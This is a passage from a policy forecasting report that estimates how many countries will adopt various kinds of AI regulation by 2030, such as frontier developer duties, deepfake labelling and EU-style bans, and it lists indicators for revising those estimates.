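| Approach | Countries now | Median forecast for the end of 2030 | 80% range | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier duties of the US state type | 0 | 2 | 0–5 | 80% |
| Chinese-style assessment before launch | 0 | 0 | 0–2 | 40% |
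| Guidelines without a statute | At least 5 | 8 | 4–15 | Nearly certain |

Legal duties for frontier AI developers could spread quickly because the laws are short and cover few companies. Illinois's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Three states passed similar laws in less than a year. Foreign governments have been slower, but Illinois may give them more reason to legislate. Its law will require annual independent audits (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), and a government that wants an auditor to answer its own questions will need its own law.

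The most likely adopters are rich countries with AI safety institutes, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. South Korea already has a computing threshold and safety duties for the largest models, so it could qualify by adding published plans and incident reports. If Congress passes a federal version, the median forecast should rise from two countries to four, because foreign drafters would have a single national text to copy and the White House would find it hard to object.

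Chinese-style assessment is less likely to be copied because it needs trained examiners and a way to keep unapproved services offline. Russia is the most plausible adopter, since its new law already ties approved models to official values and the government could add a test to enforce that. Vietnam is another possibility. The chance that three or more countries adopt the approach by 2030 is only about 5%, because each would have to build this capacity within four years.

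Guidelines without a statute will probably remain popular, but the countries that rely on them may change a lot. Australia is one of the clearest examples. It decided not to pass a law specifically on AI and relied on existing laws and a voluntary safety standard, according to the University of Zurich's tracker of AI policy. Britain, New Zealand, Singapore and, for now, India also take this approach. India has about a 60% chance of passing a general AI law by the end of 2030, and Britain about 50%. Lower-income countries that can't afford a new regulator are likely to replace any that do.

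The total depends on what counts as a stated policy. By Comparitech's figures, 98 countries have neither a comprehensive AI law nor one in preparation. If one in ten of them published a policy of relying on guidelines, there would be about ten such countries. Counting every government without a law would give a number several times larger, but most of those governments haven't chosen any approach.

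### Which provisions will be most common

In 2030, the AI-specific duty on companies found in the largest number of countries will probably be to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video (about an 80% chance). Criminal laws against people who make sexual deepfakes could be even more common, but this forecast doesn't count them.

Six countries outside the EU have already adopted such a duty: China, South Korea, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, India and Russia, where it takes effect on March 1, 2027. Five of the six did so in the last two years. At that rate, 10 more would follow by the end of 2030, bringing the total to 16. The total may be slightly higher because many ministries can order labelling without a new act of parliament, as India's did. A reasonable median forecast is 18, with an 80% range of 11 to 26.

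Labels on text will spread less than labels on audio and video. The EU's rules, in force since August 2, 2026, cover AI-generated text for the public unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control (Tridwip, 2026, *EU introduces world's first AI law*). India's rule leaves text out, and Xinhua describes Russia's as covering only audio and visual content. A label might reduce the obvious danger of a fake video of a minister, but much ordinary writing now involves some AI, and a regulator would struggle to prove which unlabelled paragraphs came from a machine.

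A notice that a chatbot isn't human could become nearly as common, because adding one costs companies almost nothing. South Korea already requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

There is about a 60% chance that a list of banned uses will be the most widely copied EU marker other than the statute itself. Kazakhstan and Peru already have one. Comparitech reports that Kazakhstan's covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, detect emotions without consent or rate people socially. About six countries outside the EU will probably have a full list by 2030, and more will ban one or two of the same uses. Duties before sale are the next most likely to be the most widely copied, but governments have often copied them in a form too weak to count. Fines based on turnover will probably be the rarest.

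### Signs that should change the forecast

The table lists 12 events that tend to come before wider adoption. The starting estimate is a 77% chance that at least one country adopts an EU-style law and a 15% chance that three or more do.

| Indicator | Date or threshold | Source to watch | How to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of South Korea's grace period | January 22, 2027, and the following year | South Korea's science ministry | First fines: more binding laws with modest penalties. An extension: fewer binding duties |
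| Malaysia's AI Governance Bill | In parliament by March 31, 2027 | Malaysian parliament | EU-style up if it adds turnover fines or general-purpose duties; no change otherwise |
| Brazil's final vote | By the end of 2027 | Chamber of Deputies and official gazette | Law with four markers: three or more rises to 23%. Bill rejected: falls to 8% |
| Indian AI bill | In parliament by the end of 2027 | IT ministry and Indian parliament | Chance of an Indian statute rises from 60% to 85%; guidelines down |
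| EU harmonised standards for high-risk AI | Main standards listed before December 2, 2027 | EU Official Journal | Listed: EU-style up slightly. Missing: another delay becomes more likely |
| Start of the EU's high-risk duties | December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 | EU Official Journal | Another delay: chance of at least one EU-style law falls to 70% |
| First EU penalty on a general-purpose model provider | By the end of 2028 | European Commission's AI Office | Company pays and stays: general-purpose duties up. It withdraws models: down |
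| US federal statute with frontier duties | By the end of 2028 | Congress.gov | Median for frontier duties rises from two countries to four |
| US trade agreements that restrict partners' AI laws | Two binding agreements by the end of 2027 | US Trade Representative | Chance of at least one EU-style law falls to 71% |
| Draft of a general Chinese AI law | Published for comment by the end of 2028 | National People's Congress | With testing before launch: chance of a foreign copy rises from 40% to 50% |
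| Council of Europe AI convention | Five ratifications, including three by member states, by the end of 2027 | Council of Europe Treaty Office | Principles-based laws up; EU-style down slightly |
| Major AI accident | By the end of 2028, as defined above | Official inquiries | At least one EU-style law rises to 87%; at least one country with frontier duties, to 90% |

The first two dates are close. South Korea's law took effect on January 22, 2026, with a one-year grace period, according to *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance* (Chung, 2026). Malaysia's digital minister said in September that the country's AI governance bill would reach parliament by the first quarter of 2027, according to *AI Governance Bill expected by early 2027, says Gobind* (The Star, 2026). A delay of a few months in Malaysia would mean little, because governments often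 miss such dates and the bill's content will matter more than its timing.

An EU penalty on a model provider could encourage large countries to adopt similar rules more than small ones. If the developer pays and keeps selling its models in Europe, Brazil or India may conclude that it can impose similar duties. Malaysia has less reason to, because its market is much smaller. If the United States responded with new tariffs, the penalty might discourage more governments than it encouraged.

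A country can ratify the Council of Europe convention without adopting any of the EU's markers, so ratification alone would not be a success for the AI Act. The convention had 17 signatories and no ratifications when Comparitech counted in early 2026, and it needs five ratifications to take effect. The United States is unlikely to ratify it soon. In February 2026 the head of the US delegation in New Delhi said that the country "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to Dawn.

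Some indicators will move together, and a forecaster shouldn't count the same news twice. If the European standards are late, the EU may postpone the high-risk duties for that reason, so the two events justify only one update. Similarly, a major accident could bring forward votes in Brazil, India and Washington, all within a few months of one another.

December 2, 2027 would be a good day to redo the calculation. By then the new Brazilian Congress will have had most of a year to vote, Malaysia should have published its bill, and South Korea will have been able to issue fines for ten months. The EU will have either started applying its main high-risk duties or postponed them a second time.
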